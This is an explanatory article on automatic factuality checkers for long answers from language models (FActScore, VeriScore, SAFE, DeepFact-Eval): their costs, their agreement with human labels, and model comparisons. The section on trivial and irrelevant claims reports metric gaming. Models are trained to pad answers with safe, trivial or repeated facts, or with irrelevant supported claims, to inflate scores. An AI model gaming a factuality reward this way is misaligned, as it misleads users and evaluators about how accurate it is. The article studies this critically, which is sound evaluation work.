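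OpenAI's third verdict, "unsure", keeps such claims separate, but the error rate depends on how OpenAI counts them. If o3 labels 34 of 40 claims true, 2 false and 4 unsure, the error rate is 5% if only false claims count as errors and 15% if unsure claims count too. OpenAI publishes claim-level error rates but does not state which rule it used.

For each verdict, o3 has to provide links, excerpts and a short explanation so that a person can check its work. But o3 was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers.

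### Adding up

The FActScore estimator should mark two of the four claims in the Hollen sentence as supported, the ones about Uppsala and the flora, for a score of 50%. VeriScore would also give 50%, but with one of two claims supported, because its claim about the flora includes the wrong year and so fails. SAFE would give the same score as the FActScore estimator unless its relevance check removed the remark about the delight. The o3 grader would probably list three claims and mark one as false, for an error rate of 33%, or a precision of 67%.

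The released FActScore software departs from the published formula. By default it lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, or roughly two sentences, according to the software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Release notes that Safety CLI reproduces compare this penalty to the one in BLEU, an older measure for machine translation. BLEU's formula, with claims in place of words and ten as the target length, multiplies the score of an answer with *n* claims by

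exp(1 − 10 ÷ n)

An answer with eight supported claims and no errors would score 78% instead of 100%, and one with five would score 37%. The Hollen sentence has four claims, and its score would fall from 50% to 11% if it were submitted as a complete answer.

FActScore's penalty for short answers discourages a model from writing a single safe sentence, but the penalized score is no longer the share of supported claims. According to the software's documentation, the penalty should have little effect on rankings unless a model habitually writes very short answers. The software reports the score both with and without the penalty, and users can turn the penalty off. Anyone publishing a FActScore for short answers should therefore state whether it includes the penalty.

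VeriScore discourages short answers by combining precision and recall in F1@K. A claim-level error rate such as OpenAI's contains no comparable correction.

### Cost and speed

Running the FActScore estimator costs about $1 in OpenAI model fees per 100 sentences. Checking a ChatGPT biography of about eight sentences therefore costs 8 cents, compared with $4 for human annotation.

VeriScore can cost much more because of its longer instructions and many separate model calls. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 GPT-4o answers with OpenAI's models, or about $2.60 per answer, so they trained open models for their larger experiments. The process is still slow. For a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, Rajendhran and colleagues count 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 model calls to judge the claims.

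VeriFastScore, a faster checker, searches for each sentence in an answer instead of each claim and collects all the snippets, about 186 per answer. A small model then reads the answer and the snippets together and lists the claims with a verdict on each, all in a single pass.

| Checker | Reported cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore estimator | about $0.08 for a biography of eight sentences | – |
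| VeriScore with OpenAI's models | about $2.60 | – |
| VeriScore, search fees only | $0.017 | 104 seconds |
| VeriFastScore, search fees only | $0.011 | 23 seconds |

Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, although the average times they list give a ratio of about 4.5. OpenAI does not report the cost of its grader, but an answer with 35 claims would need one call to list the claims, four calls to check them, and up to 105 searches.

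A single pass is difficult for a model that has not been trained for it. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the task with three examples, it found no verifiable claims in about 29% of the answers. They trained VeriFastScore on about 9,000 answers that VeriScore had checked, so it can also learn VeriScore's mistakes. In a manual review of 21 answers, VeriFastScore missed claims in 29% of them, and in half of these cases it listed only claims from the last few sentences. A method that predicted the score directly, without listing any claims, failed on new answers.

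VeriFastScore also changes the recall formula. VeriScore counts only supported claims, but the published formula for VeriFastScore counts all verifiable claims, including unsupported ones. The two can therefore give different scores even when they reach the same verdicts. If K is 20 and an answer has 10 supported and 10 unsupported claims, VeriScore gives a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.5, while VeriFastScore gives a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.67.

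FaStFact, the checker by Wan and colleagues, saves time by extracting claims from several sentences at once. *ElementCheck* reports that it also skips the search when the judge model is confident about a claim, and otherwise reads longer parts of documents instead of snippets. Skipping the search is risky because the model may be confident but wrong. In tests by Min and colleagues, judge models did much worse from memory alone than with retrieved passages.

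### Checking research reports

Snippets are rarely enough to verify or refute a claim in a long research report, because the evidence may be spread over a whole paper or several papers. Checkers that rely on snippets often mark such claims unsupported only because they found no evidence. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues developed for these reports, reads whole documents.

It works on sentences instead of atomic claims, to avoid errors in splitting. If any part of a sentence is wrong or inconclusive, the whole sentence receives that label, so the wrong year would make the entire Hollen sentence fail. The check has five steps:

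1. The agent reads the full report to work out what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes several search queries aimed at different kinds of documents.
3. It retrieves documents through Google and summarises them.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It searches again if the evidence is insufficient and the budget allows, and otherwise gives a verdict with its reasons.

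The agent looks beyond the sources the report cites, because a report can accurately describe a paper that later research has overturned. Checking only the citation would miss this.

With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval processes about 517,000 tokens and costs $1.16 per sentence, so checking a report with 200 factual sentences would cost about $232. Checking ten related sentences together lowers the cost to $0.21 per sentence, or $42 for the report, but makes the checks somewhat less accurate. DeepFact-Eval can only compare claims with published work, so it cannot resolve a claim that would need a new experiment.

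## How well automatic checkers agree with people

An automatic checker can estimate a model's average score accurately and still mislabel many individual claims. Min and colleagues tested their FActScore estimator for both kinds of accuracy, using human labels for biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI.

### Average scores and single verdicts

The estimator became known for an error rate below 2%. This rate is the gap, in percentage points, between the estimator's average score for a system and the average from human labels, not the share of wrong verdicts. No version of the estimator kept the gap below 2 points for all three systems.

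| Source of the score | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA judge with the hidden-word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| LLaMA judge alone | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| ChatGPT judge | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Coin toss for each claim | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A user can keep the error below 2 points only by picking the best version of the estimator for each system, which requires the human labels. Labeling each fact by coin toss would have come within 9 points of the human score for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The two versions that Min and colleagues recommend, the LLaMA judge with the hidden-word test and the ChatGPT judge, did rank the three systems correctly. Their scores also correlated with each other at 0.99 across biographies from 12 models and from human writers. In a small trial outside biographies, using ten ChatGPT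 summaries of research papers, the estimator put factual precision at 73.6%, compared with 66.2% from human raters.

Min and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well each judge identified individual unsupported claims. The score combines the share of the judge's rejections that people agreed with and the share of people's rejections that the judge matched. On ChatGPT's biographies, the LLaMA judge with the hidden-word test scored 70.5% and the ChatGPT judge scored 80.2%.

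Based on these figures and the average scores, the LLaMA version wrongly accepted roughly 12% of all claims and wrongly rejected another 12%. Almost a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, but the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, so its average was only 0.4 points off. The ChatGPT judge wrongly accepted about 11% and wrongly rejected about 4%. It made far fewer mistakes, but most were wrong acceptances, so its average was 6.8 points too high.

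The cancellation depends on the share of claims that are unsupported. By the same estimate, the LLaMA version missed 30% of the unsupported claims and rejected 21% of the supported ones. A more accurate text has fewer unsupported claims to miss and more supported ones to reject. If those two rates stayed the same, a text with 5% unsupported claims would appear to have 23%. This probably helps explain why the LLaMA version scored PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three systems, 10 points too low.

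### Agreement claim by claim

Most later studies report how often a checker and people give the same verdict. Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers' labels on about 16,000 biographical claims and found 72% agreement. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* compared three checkers' verdicts on 786 biographical claims with the majority verdict of three people who could search the whole web.

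Two newer tests date from October 2026. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected claims from model answers about rumours on Japanese social media, and three professional annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking evidence.

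| Checker | Claims | Reference labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, tested by Wei and colleagues | about 16,000 from biographies | crowd workers using Wikipedia | 72% |
| FActScore estimator, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* | 786 from biographies | majority of three people with web access | 70% |
| SAFE, same test | same | same | 84% |
| BAFE, same test | same | same | 89% |
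| VeriScore, tested by Amatya and colleagues | 203 from biographies and other answers | two people, where they agreed | 84% |
| OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 | not published | people judging independently | 75% |
| Six judge models, tested by Niwa and colleagues | 1,738 from Japanese answers | three professional annotators | 65% to 75% |
| SAFE, tested by Huang and colleagues | 621 from research reports | specialists' revised labels | 56% |
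| VeriScore, same test | same | same | 53% |
| DeepFact-Eval, same test | same | same | 83% |

A checker's rate of agreement with people means little unless we know what share of the claims were true. In the length study, GPT-4o's biographies scored above 90% on factual precision. If the 786 claims used to compare checkers with people came from similar biographies, a program that accepted every claim would have agreed with people about nine times in ten, as often as the best checker did.

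The published counts allow a firmer comparison for the research reports. The specialists labelled about 59% of the 621 claims as supported, so accepting every claim would have matched their labels more often than either SAFE or VeriScore did. SAFE and VeriScore, which read only search snippets, accepted just 41% and 37% of the supported claims, respectively. DeepFact-Eval did much better, but the labels may favour its way of searching and reasoning because it was one of the agents whose evidence the specialists reviewed when they revised the labels.

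In Amatya and colleagues' test of VeriScore, the two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both had labelled. VeriScore matched one of them on 80% and the other on 75%, so it agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The 84% in the table is higher because it leaves out the claims on which the two annotators differed. The annotators received search results with each claim, so the test is a poor measure of whether VeriScore finds the right evidence.

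Automatic checkers err in different directions. VeriScore is too strict, so its scores probably understate precision. The annotators' shared verdict agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The judge model in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* was too lenient. Fifteen researchers assessed 80 claims with their citations, and in 85% of the disagreements the judge found full support where the researchers did not. Agreement reached 75% after excluding one system whose claims the researchers found confusing.

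The instructions given to a judge model can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, GPT-4o compared pairs of long factual answers under two standard sets of instructions. It matched the reference verdict 63% of the time with one set and 78% with the other.

A judge's verdicts can also depend on what else it reads. Niwa and colleagues gave six models the passage that settled each claim, then added the user's question and the full answer. With the added text, the open model LLM-jp-4 accepted 93% of the claims, up from 54%, although it was told to judge only the claim. The other three open models showed a similar bias, apparently because they treated the rest of the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. OpenAI's o3 grader also reads the full answer, but it is probably less prone to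 this bias because it is a large commercial model.

All six models were 4 to 12 points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on background details. The gap was statistically significant for three of them. Background details outnumbered direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so a checker's overall accuracy mainly reflects its performance on the claims that matter less to the user.

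### Who is right when they disagree

Some developers attribute low agreement to human error. Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 of the claims on which SAFE and the crowd workers differed, and found that SAFE was correct on 76% of them. They concluded that a checker like SAFE can outperform crowd workers.

Wei and colleagues judged these cases themselves, with access to the whole web. The crowd workers' labels came from the FActScore biographies, so they reflect Wikipedia alone. If a worker had rejected a true claim that Wikipedia omits, Wei and colleagues would have counted it as a human error. The 76% therefore partly measures the difference between Wikipedia and Google. It also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points because it is based on 100 claims.

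If SAFE and the crowd workers were both right wherever they agreed, SAFE's overall accuracy would be about 93% and the workers' at most 79%. But in the test with 786 claims, where people could search the web, SAFE agreed with them on only 84%. The two tests used different claims, so the figures could differ anyway, but the gap suggests that SAFE and the crowd workers were both wrong on some of the claims they agreed on.

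OpenAI makes a similar argument for the grader it used on prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75%. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of claims, who inspected them, what evidence they used, or how often the grader was right. It also doesn't give an agreement figure for the o3 grader it used on LongFact and biographies.

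With 75% agreement, the grader and the people disagreed on a quarter of the claims. If each claim was marked either right or wrong, one side must have marked at least an eighth of them as wrong. Either the sample contained many errors, or that side marked many correct claims as wrong. Such false alarms would matter most for a new model with few real errors.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examine disagreements between automatic checkers and human labels in more detail. They collected 1,749 statements from 14 public test sets, each with a source document and a human label, and ran four language models on them. For 40% of the statements, at least one model disagreed with the label. Three other automatic judges kept only the disagreements in which the model's reasoning seemed sound, which left 344. Five of the authors then reviewed these, with two people checking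 each statement.

| Finding | Statements | Share of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The statement was ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% |

The models were right more often than wrong, but almost half of the cases had no clear answer. In one typical ambiguous case, the statement said "Red Devils" where the document said "United". A reader who didn't know that this is Manchester United's nickname might not accept the statement. The selection of cases also favoured the models, because the automatic judges had already removed disagreements with weak reasoning. The reviewers saw the model's reasoning as they decided, which may have swayed them.

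Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the checkers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth among nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that had helped to find the wrong labels, since the corrections might have favoured them.

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence on whether reviewers defer to a machine, because the researchers knew the right answer for 143 of their claims. After specialists had judged the claims, an agent showed them its own verdicts and evidence. The specialists switched to the agent's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right, but in only 4 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong. They did weigh the evidence, though a persuasive agent could still mislead them.

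On another 16 of the 143 claims, the specialist and the agent were both wrong. A review limited to disagreements would miss most such errors, so it can show that a checker is better than its human labels without showing that the checker is accurate.

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on Factcheck-Bench, the set of labelled ChatGPT answers, and it agreed with 82% of the labels. They then had people re-label the disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts, and raised their estimate of its accuracy to 93%. This procedure is fairer than the one behind SAFE's 76%. But they also did not count disagreements over ambiguous or subjective claims as errors in the higher figure, so it does not mean that the checker was right in every reclassified case.

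### Trivial, repeated and irrelevant claims

Even a checker that judges every claim correctly can give a high score to a useless text. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct (a small open model) and GPT-2 (a much weaker one from 2019) to write biographies that consisted largely of safe statements. One style favoured trivial facts, such as that a footballer is a professional player. The other repeated an easy fact in different words.

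| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

On plain FActScore, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. SAFE, which searches the web, also favored trivial biographies, scoring Mistral at 84.8% with them and 61.7% with ordinary ones. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then added filler. With enough filler, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

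Core selects claims after the checker has split the text and before it judges them. A program tests whether any claim implies another, and Core never keeps both claims in such a pair, so a text can't get credit for both "she was a pilot" and "she was the command module pilot". Core also limits the number of claims that don't follow from the original sentence, because splitting can introduce mistakes.

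Core then gives each remaining claim a weight for how informative it is:

weight = −log P(claim | a bland statement)

The bland statements hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A claim with a 90% probability given such a statement has a weight of about 0.1 (using natural logarithms), while one with a 1% probability has a weight of 4.6. If several bland statements apply, Core uses the one that makes the claim most probable, and it ignores claims that a bland statement already implies. It then chooses the permitted selection with the greatest total weight and sends only the claims in that selection to the judge.

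Core also keeps a model from getting credit for hedging between alternatives. If a text lists both possible results of a coin toss, an ordinary checker can count one as right and score the text 50%. Core can keep the combined claim that the coin landed on both sides, which is false, and score the text zero.

Core can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, SAFE gave Mistral's ordinary answers 83.4% without Core and 71.3% with it, so scores with and without the filter aren't comparable. The weights don't measure relevance, so a surprising and true statement about the wrong person still earns credit unless users add a separate test for relevance.

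Amatya and colleagues found that irrelevant claims can also earn credit during training. They retrained a model with FactGRPO, which rewards answers for supported claims. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model had no information about him and described what garden designers generally do. The factual part of the reward was still 0.93, out of a maximum of just under 1.

Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, at the low end of the range for models that wrote long answers. The highest share was 46%. The experiment therefore shows that the reward gives credit for irrelevant claims, but not that training made them more common. Training ran for only about a tenth of the published number of steps, and longer training might have had a larger effect.

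Amatya and colleagues then used a language model to remove irrelevant claims from the VeriScore results. Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. These drops are probably too large, because the human annotators judged only 55% of the removed claims irrelevant. Song and colleagues had found a similar problem with SAFE's relevance check.

### Correcting for the checker's errors

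The more accurate a text is, the more a checker's false alarms distort its error rate. Suppose a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. If the true claim-level error rate is *e*, the checker reports

q = 0.80e + 0.03(1 − e)

| True error rate | Reported error rate | Share of flagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 87% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 75% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 58% |
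| 2% | 4.5% | 35% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |

Suppose a checker misses 20% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. If 20% of a model's claims are false, the missed errors and false alarms mostly cancel out, and the reported error rate is 18.4%. If 2% are false, the reported rate is 4.5%, more than double the true rate. A tenfold improvement therefore looks like a fourfold one. Even a model that made no errors would have a reported rate of about 3%.

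If people have labelled enough claims to measure the checker's two error rates, anyone can reverse the formula:

e = (q − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03)

With a false-alarm rate of 3%, a reported error rate of 4.54% implies a true rate of 2%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the checker flags 2% of true claims, the same reported rate implies a true error rate of 3.3%, and if it flags 4%, the true error rate is 0.7%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 true claims with reliable labels.

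It is often better to label a sample of the very claims that the checker has just judged, from both the flagged and the accepted ones. Take 10,000 claims with a true error rate of 2%. The checker flags 454 and accepts 9,546. Suppose people label 200 of the flagged claims and find that 70 are false, then label 1,000 of the accepted claims and find 4 false ones. The estimated number of false claims is

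454 × 70/200 + 9,546 × 4/1,000 ≈ 159 + 38 = 197

With the checker, the estimated error rate is 2.0%, with a 95% range of roughly 1.6% to 2.6%. Labelling 1,200 randomly chosen claims without a checker would give a range of about 1.3% to 3.0%. The checker narrows the range because it helps people find most of the errors. The sample of accepted claims is still essential because it is the only way to find errors the checker missed.

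The audit of VeriScore shows how large a correction can be. Before any factuality training, the base model that Amatya and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a VeriScore precision of 35.1% on biographies. If 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones are in fact supported, its precision is

0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 ≈ 57%

The annotators' shared verdicts covered only about 80 rejected claims, which alone leaves a range of roughly 50% to 64%. The correction is also approximate because the sample mixed biographies with other answers from six models and left out claims the annotators disagreed on.

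Errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected score. If people wrongly reject 1% of true claims, an actual error rate of 2% is measured as about 3%. A correction calculated for one model also doesn't apply to a more accurate one, even with the same checker. In the table above, 87% of flagged claims are false when the actual error rate is 20%, but only 35% are false when it is 2%, so each new model needs its own labelled sample.

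## Comparisons of model sizes and families under one checker

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The factual precision of its biographies was 8% in *Beyond Precision*, 26% in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) and 35% in tests by Amatya and colleagues. Since the model was the same, the differences must come from the checkers and the test conditions. For example, the checker in *Beyond Precision* accepts a claim only if the documents retrieved for the whole question support it, and runs no separate search for each claim. Researchers therefore have to use the same prompts and the same checker to compare models.

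### Twelve models in 2023

Min and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with their FActScore estimator. Twelve models wrote biographies of 500 people who had not appeared in the hand-annotated study, and human-written biographies were a thirteenth source. Annotating the roughly 6,500 texts by hand would have cost $26,000. The table gives the scores they published with their software for both recommended versions of the estimator. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training, and 7B means 7 billion parameters.

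| Model | Precision, ChatGPT judge | Precision, LLaMA judge | Claims per answer | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 60.8 | 88.2% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 37.0 | 84.2% |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6% | 46.3% | 17.1 | 100% |
| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 41.7% | 27.7 | 99.8% |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7% | 40.3% | 16.6 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.6% | 40.7% | 50.9 | 76.6% |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.7% | 36.5% | 17.4 | 100% |
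| Vicuna 7B | 38.9% | 36.9% | 45.6 | 91.0% |
| MPT Chat 7B | 30.1% | 27.9% | 37.3 | 88.8% |
| Oasst-Pythia 12B | 25.1% | 20.8% | 39.7 | 100% |
| Dolly 12B | 21.7% | 17.1% | 24.6 | 100% |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3% | 16.3% | 38.0 | 66.6% |

All twelve models scored well below the human-written biographies. The biographies had a large advantage because they came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and the estimator checks claims against Wikipedia.

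GPT-4 and ChatGPT had almost the same precision, and which one scored higher depended on which of the two judges was used. But GPT-4 made far more claims and declined slightly fewer prompts. With declined prompts included, it gave roughly 39 supported claims per person, compared with ChatGPT's 22, an improvement that precision alone doesn't show.

### More parameters

The effect of model size is clearest in Alpaca. Precision rose from 40% for the smallest version to 56% for the largest, and neither abstention nor length can explain the increase, because all three versions answered every prompt and wrote about 17 claims per biography.

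Vicuna's gain is harder to interpret because the 13B version declined 23% of the prompts and the 7B version only 9%. If each declined prompt counts as a biography with no supported claims, the 13B version scores 35.7% and the 7B version 35.4%. With the LLaMA judge, the larger version falls behind, at 31% against 34%. This penalty is harsh, but it shows that much of the larger version's lead may come from declining more prompts.

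The size of Alpaca's gain depends on the judge: 15.9 points with ChatGPT and 9.8 with LLaMA. Both figures probably understate it. On the hand-annotated ChatGPT biographies, the ChatGPT judge accepted about 26% of the unsupported claims and rejected about 7% of the supported ones. At those rates, one extra point of true precision raises the measured score by only

1 − 0.26 − 0.07 = 0.67 points

For the LLaMA judge, the factor is about 0.49, which would make Alpaca's true gain 20 to 24 points. This estimate is rough because a judge's error rates vary with the model it scores. A judge that accepted 26% of unsupported claims from every model could not give a score below 26%, yet three of the models in the table scored lower.

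Alpaca's gains from size seem to diminish as the model grows, though three sizes are too few to fit a reliable curve. With the ChatGPT judge, Alpaca gained about 9 points per doubling of size between 7B and 13B, and about 3.4 points per doubling between 13B and 65B. Some of the 65B model's lead may come from additional training text rather than size. Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA, and Meta trained the 65B LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens but the two smaller ones on 1 trillion.

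Two studies from 2026 test newer open models at more than one size. *Beyond Precision* compares two sizes of Llama-3.1 on the 183 people from the annotated FActScore study, 200 LongFact prompts, and 200 LongForm prompts, which a language model wrote to match existing documents. *Only Say What You Know* covers three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, and two small Llama models on five prompt sets. The published scores do not include abstention rates.

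| Models | Prompts | Precision | Content of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, 70B | biographies | 8.0%, 14.0% | about 36 and 38 claims |
| same | LongFact | 35.9%, 34.4% | about 30 and 35 claims |
| same | LongForm | 22.7%, 27.7% | about 18 and 21 claims |
| Qwen3 4B, 8B, 14B | average of five sets | 55.1%, 60.2%, 62.7% | recall 75%, 79%, 80% |
| same | biographies only | 26.3%, 30.7%, 35.8% | recall 62%, 65%, 64% |
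| Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3.1 8B | average of five sets | 56.4%, 62.9% | recall 63%, 68% |

Larger models were usually more precise, and this wasn't because they wrote less. The two exceptions were the 70B Llama, which scored 1.5 points below the 8B version on LongFact, and the 14B Qwen3, which scored 1 point below the 8B version on the hardest FACTORY prompts.

Both exceptions could be due to chance. The results tables give no margins of error, but if precision has a standard deviation of 20 points across answers, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points with 200 prompts and 2.5 points with 500. The real margins are probably somewhat narrower, because both models answer the same prompts and a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. For the 2023 comparison, Min and colleagues recalculated the scores on 100 random subsets of 40, 100 or 200 people, and the ranking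 mostly stayed the same.

Size is also a poor predictor of precision across families. In *Only Say What You Know*, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41% on biographies, ahead of Qwen3-14B at 36%. The Llama model first needed an extra round of training to teach it to reason before answering, and its answers contained somewhat fewer supported claims than Qwen's.

### Precision and combined scores on LongFact

Larger models look better when the ranking rewards the amount of correct information as well as precision. When Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024, they ran 13 models from four families on LongFact. GPT-4-Turbo ranked first, and they concluded that larger models were generally more factual.

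*MAD-Fact* (2025) reports a similar result for nine models from seven families on 250 LongFact prompts. In its checker, three copies of GPT-4o-mini debate each claim, optionally searching the web, and then decide by majority vote. GPT-4-Turbo again came first, and the paper concludes that larger and newer models generally do better.

That conclusion rests on F1. On precision alone, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of the nine.

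| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.7% | 44.5% | 56.9% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 86.7% | 43.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.7% | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.8% | 41.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.9% | 41.6% | 52.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.3% | 41.6% | 51.6% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 83.7% | 39.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.4% | 28.1% | 40.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90.8% | 24.9% | 37.7% |

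GPT-3.5-Turbo came last overall because it supplied the least correct information. The way *MAD-Fact* weights claims may also raise its precision. Three other models answer each question first, and a claim counts for four points if all three make it, three points if two do, and so on. A model that keeps to widely known facts therefore earns more credit for each correct claim.

The table is weak evidence about Claude's newer releases because the paper lists Claude 3 Sonnet among its tested models but reports results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a year later.

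### Rare and well-known subjects

Larger models might gain precision mainly on obscure subjects, since small models already know the basic facts about famous ones. The evidence for this is indirect, because Min and colleagues found that precision falls steeply with obscurity but did not break down the effect of model size by obscurity.

Some results suggest that model size matters more for facts about obscure subjects. The FActScore biographies include many obscure people, and the 70B Llama gained 6 points on them but none on LongFact. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 75% on LongFact and Qwen2.5-32B scored 74%. On biographies, DeepSeek-V3 scored 40% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 26%. These two models come from different companies, so size is only one possible reason for the larger gap on biographies.

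Biographies also leave more room for improvement. Between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the unsupported share of claims in biographies fell from 74% to 64%, a relative reduction of 13%. On AlpacaFact, a set of factual requests from real users, it fell from 32% to 24%, a relative reduction of 25%. In relative terms, then, the larger model improved more on the easier prompts. Settling the question would require scores for several sizes of one family, split by the prominence of the subject.

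### Newer training at similar size

Published comparisons more often cover different sizes of one model version than successive versions of the same size. *HalluLens* (2025) includes one pair of successive versions, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, in its LongWiki test. The newer version wrongly declined fewer prompts and performed comparably overall to Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost six times as large. Llama-3.3-70B had a recall of 75.5%, against 74.4% for the 405B model.

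Size also mattered little across families in this test. Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 60.1%, close to the 405B Llama's 62.0%, and it hallucinated less than Google's Gemma-2-27B, which is about twice its size.

The judge may have influenced these results. The original HalluLens setup uses Llama-3.1 models to judge answers, according to *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead. If these judges favour text from their own family, this would distort comparisons of Llama models with Qwen and Gemma more than comparisons between two Llama models.

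A newer model can also score worse because it writes more. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 2025, had the lowest LongFact precision of the six models in *Beyond Precision*, at 29%, and the highest recall, at 44%. It made about 60 claims per answer, compared with 30 to 39 for the other five. The checker uses only documents retrieved for the question, so it probably rejects many correct details that those documents leave out. Gemini had the highest precision of the six on biographies, where its answers were about as long as those of the Llama models.

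A new model version usually combines different training data, more training and a different post-training method. Comparisons between versions can show that one is more factually precise than another, but not which of these changes caused the difference.

### What post-training changes

Post-training, which turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant, affects how long the model's answers are and when it declines to answer. The 2023 comparison contains three pairs of models that share a starting point but had different post-training.

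| Starting model | Assistant | Precision, ChatGPT judge | Claims per answer | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Alpaca 7B | 39.7% | 17.4 | 100% |
| LLaMA 7B | Vicuna 7B | 38.9% | 45.6 | 91.0% |
| LLaMA 13B | Alpaca 13B | 47.7% | 16.6 | 100% |
| LLaMA 13B | Vicuna 13B | 46.6% | 50.9 | 76.6% |
| Pythia 12B | Oasst-Pythia 12B | 25.1% | 39.7 | 100% |
| Pythia 12B | Dolly 12B | 21.7% | 24.6 | 100% |

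Alpaca was trained on text generated by InstructGPT, and Vicuna on conversations with ChatGPT. At both sizes, Vicuna made more than twice as many claims as Alpaca, with almost the same precision. Oasst-Pythia also wrote much more than Dolly and was slightly more precise. In all three pairs, post-training had a large effect on how much the model wrote but little effect on its precision.

Precision varied more between model families than between sizes of Alpaca. The two 7B assistants built on LLaMA had higher precision than both 12B assistants built on Pythia. Among the 7B models, precision ranged from 17% for StableLM to 40% for Alpaca, a wider gap than that between Alpaca 7B and Alpaca 65B. Min and colleagues suggest the choice of starting model, the data and the training recipe as possible reasons, but their comparison cannot separate them.

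Three pairs from 2023 are too few to support a general rule, and post-training has since become much more extensive. It can now lower precision considerably, as it has in some reasoning models.

### Reasoning models and their predecessors

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and receives a reward for good ones. Chen and colleagues compared two such models with non-reasoning models of the same size from the same developer: Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They used VeriScore to check the answers to six sets of prompts.

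| Prompts | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 73.6% (33.8) | 56.7% (42.8) | 75.0% (43.1) | 65.3% (42.1) |
| Biographies | 26.5% (10.1) | 15.5% (10.7) | 39.8% (24.0) | 31.8% (19.0) |
| FactBench, hardest prompts | 62.2% (26.1) | 46.1% (31.5) | 62.9% (34.2) | 50.1% (30.5) |
| Average of six sets | 51.4% (21.9) | 38.3% (27.3) | 55.0% (30.7) | 44.7% (27.0) |

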